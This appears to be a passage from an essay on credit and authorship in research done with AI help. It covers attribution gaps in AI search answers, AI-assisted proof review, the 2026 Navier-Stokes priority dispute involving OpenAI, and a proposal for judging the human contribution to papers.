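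Radu and Rocher write that research by amateurs, beginners and underrepresented groups tends to lead to more breakthroughs, yet gets fewer citations than the follow-up work of established researchers. This would often be true of a forum post and the conference paper that formalises it. They conclude that a language model cannot be an author, because it cannot be accountable, and that researchers remain responsible for crediting the right people. They make this argument in a short letter to a journal and do not measure how often models get attribution wrong.

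In *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 14,000 real conversations with models that can search the web to estimate the "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages a model reads minus the number it cites. Creative Commons reports, apparently from the same research, that more than 30% of answers from leading models gave no attribution.

The attribution gap measures whether a model acknowledges the sources it used, so a model with no gap could still credit the wrong person for an idea. If it reads only Bostrom's paper and cites it accurately, a reader who wants to know where the idea came from will learn about Bostrom and Omohundro but not about Yudkowsky's earlier statement.

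Models can also help to find forgotten sources. After submitting the first version of *The Veto Variable*, Clark searched for earlier work with an AI search tool on 1 September 2026. The search found several older versions of his picture of machines managing humanity instead of destroying it, including E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* from 1909 and a 1950 story by Isaac Asimov. Clark added them to the paper and explained that he had not known them when he developed the argument, and was crediting them so that readers could judge his claim to originality. This is a good way to treat what Merton would call an anticipation or an adumbration. However, none of the works Clark lists from that search is a forum post, so it may have missed relevant posts, as ordinary literature searches do.

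### Who is the author when models help?

Clark's paper also shows how much formal work a model can do without being credited as an author. His declaration on AI use describes 45 rounds of review by panels of language models. He then gave the five most contested derivations, with no background, to six more models. Unanimous verdicts from four of them determined the final form of several statements, including the conditions attached to his main claim. He also acknowledges that models proposed some of the wording.

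Of the six kinds of contribution, the models helped with defining and with checking proofs. Clark takes responsibility for all the substantive judgments and any remaining errors. That is a good reason for him to be the sole author under Radu and Rocher's standard and under the medical editors' criteria, which also require accountability. But it means that readers can no longer reliably tell from a byline who worked out a piece of mathematics, only who is accountable for it. They have to learn the rest from the declaration, and few papers have one as detailed as Clark's.

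### The Navier-Stokes dispute

Mathematicians had a much more public argument about credit in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether the velocity of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI, the system proved that it can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The company released the proof in writing and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

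Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had been working on closely related questions for about a year. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives the following dates, some from Buckmaster and some from OpenAI:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
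| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain key results on two related sets of fluid equations |
| 22 August | Lean verifies the first of their AI-generated proofs |
| 1 September | OpenAI starts work after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved |
| 3 September | Buckmaster contacts an OpenAI mathematician, having heard that news of his progress has reached the company |
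| 5 September | OpenAI's system reaches its result |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces it |

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used several AI models themselves, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They spent the days after 22 August trying to turn difficult machine-written arguments into readable papers. OpenAI's system took 88 hours, with about 10,000 agents running at once and exchanging 2.7 million messages.

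Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice suggested leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked at Anthropic. Bubeck disputes this account. OpenAI denies that its solution had any ties to other research (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage the subject.

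Several people have a claim to credit here even if every denial is true. Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa on how external forces can make a fluid break down. OpenAI's system produced the proof, and OpenAI began when it did because of a rumour that someone had succeeded. A rumour contains no mathematics and no citation format has a place for it, but it helps a competitor decide which problem to assign 10,000 agents to.

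The case also shows that the priority rule suits two-stage work badly when machines do one stage in days. Buckmaster and Alpöge delayed publication to make their proofs readable, which is what Thurston thought mathematicians should value most. If credit goes to whoever announces first, that delay is a mistake, and it makes more sense to release the machine's output at once and let others explain it.

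In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász did not excuse OpenAI's alleged conduct but objected to the idea that scooping was rare before. He said he always thinks twice before discussing unfinished work, because some people will take an idea and pursue it themselves. Others forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover what they heard in it. Juhász compared this to a language model that had the conversation in its training data, but stressed that he was not saying this had happened with Navier-Stokes.

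Juhász wanted to separate competition from attribution and from the handling of confidences, which is a useful distinction. Working on a problem because a rival is close to solving it may be unpleasant, but it doesn't deprive the rival of credit, whereas using the rival's private remarks without acknowledgement does. By the same test, most people who formalise a public forum post would have done nothing wrong, provided they cite it.

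### Proofs as raw data

In October, OpenAI changed how it released results. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results in mathematics, computer science and physics, and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to turn the results into scientific understanding. On their advice, it published the mathematics for researchers to interpret as they liked, planned an outside group to explain the computer science, and held back the physics until a team of experts had decided how to release it.

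IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026) reports, from interviews by The Verge, that many researchers were still irritated. Early that month OpenAI had released hundreds of preprints at once, and mathematicians were struggling to keep up. Some now asked why the company should choose which experts controlled the process.

The announcement's description of raw data and the complaint both affect credit, though neither is directly about it. If a proof is only data, much of the credit should go to the people who explain it, and a company that picks the shepherds has some influence over who those people are. But it would be odd to call a machine's proof of a famous conjecture raw data if the same proof would be considered a great achievement for a person.

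Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes judging the human part of a paper by setting aside everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and crediting what remains. Guo expects this to include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics. Authors would also say what they used AI for, such as searching the literature, repairing a proof or formalising it.

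This is nearly the reverse of Jaffe and Quinn's plan to reward rigorous proof because too few people were willing to do the work. If machines will do that work easily, the argument is much weaker. Under Guo's rule, Yudkowsky and Omohundro would gain credit for seeing that convergent goals were a problem worth studying. Turner and colleagues would keep their credit for deciding to measure power by averaging over reward functions, but would get less for the proofs.

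In Guo's list, "formalising" probably means translating a finished argument into a language like Lean. Defining corrigibility is a different task, because there is no agreed statement to translate and the hard part is deciding what the idea should mean. So a rule that takes away machine-checkable work would not necessarily take much away from the people who choose definitions.

The rule is harder to apply to old work. A current model could easily reproduce the definition of POWER, or the five desiderata for a shutdown button, but it was very likely trained on the papers they come from. Merton's warning about reading old texts with a clear result in mind applies to models as well. Finding out whether a model could have produced a definition would require testing a model that had not been trained on it.
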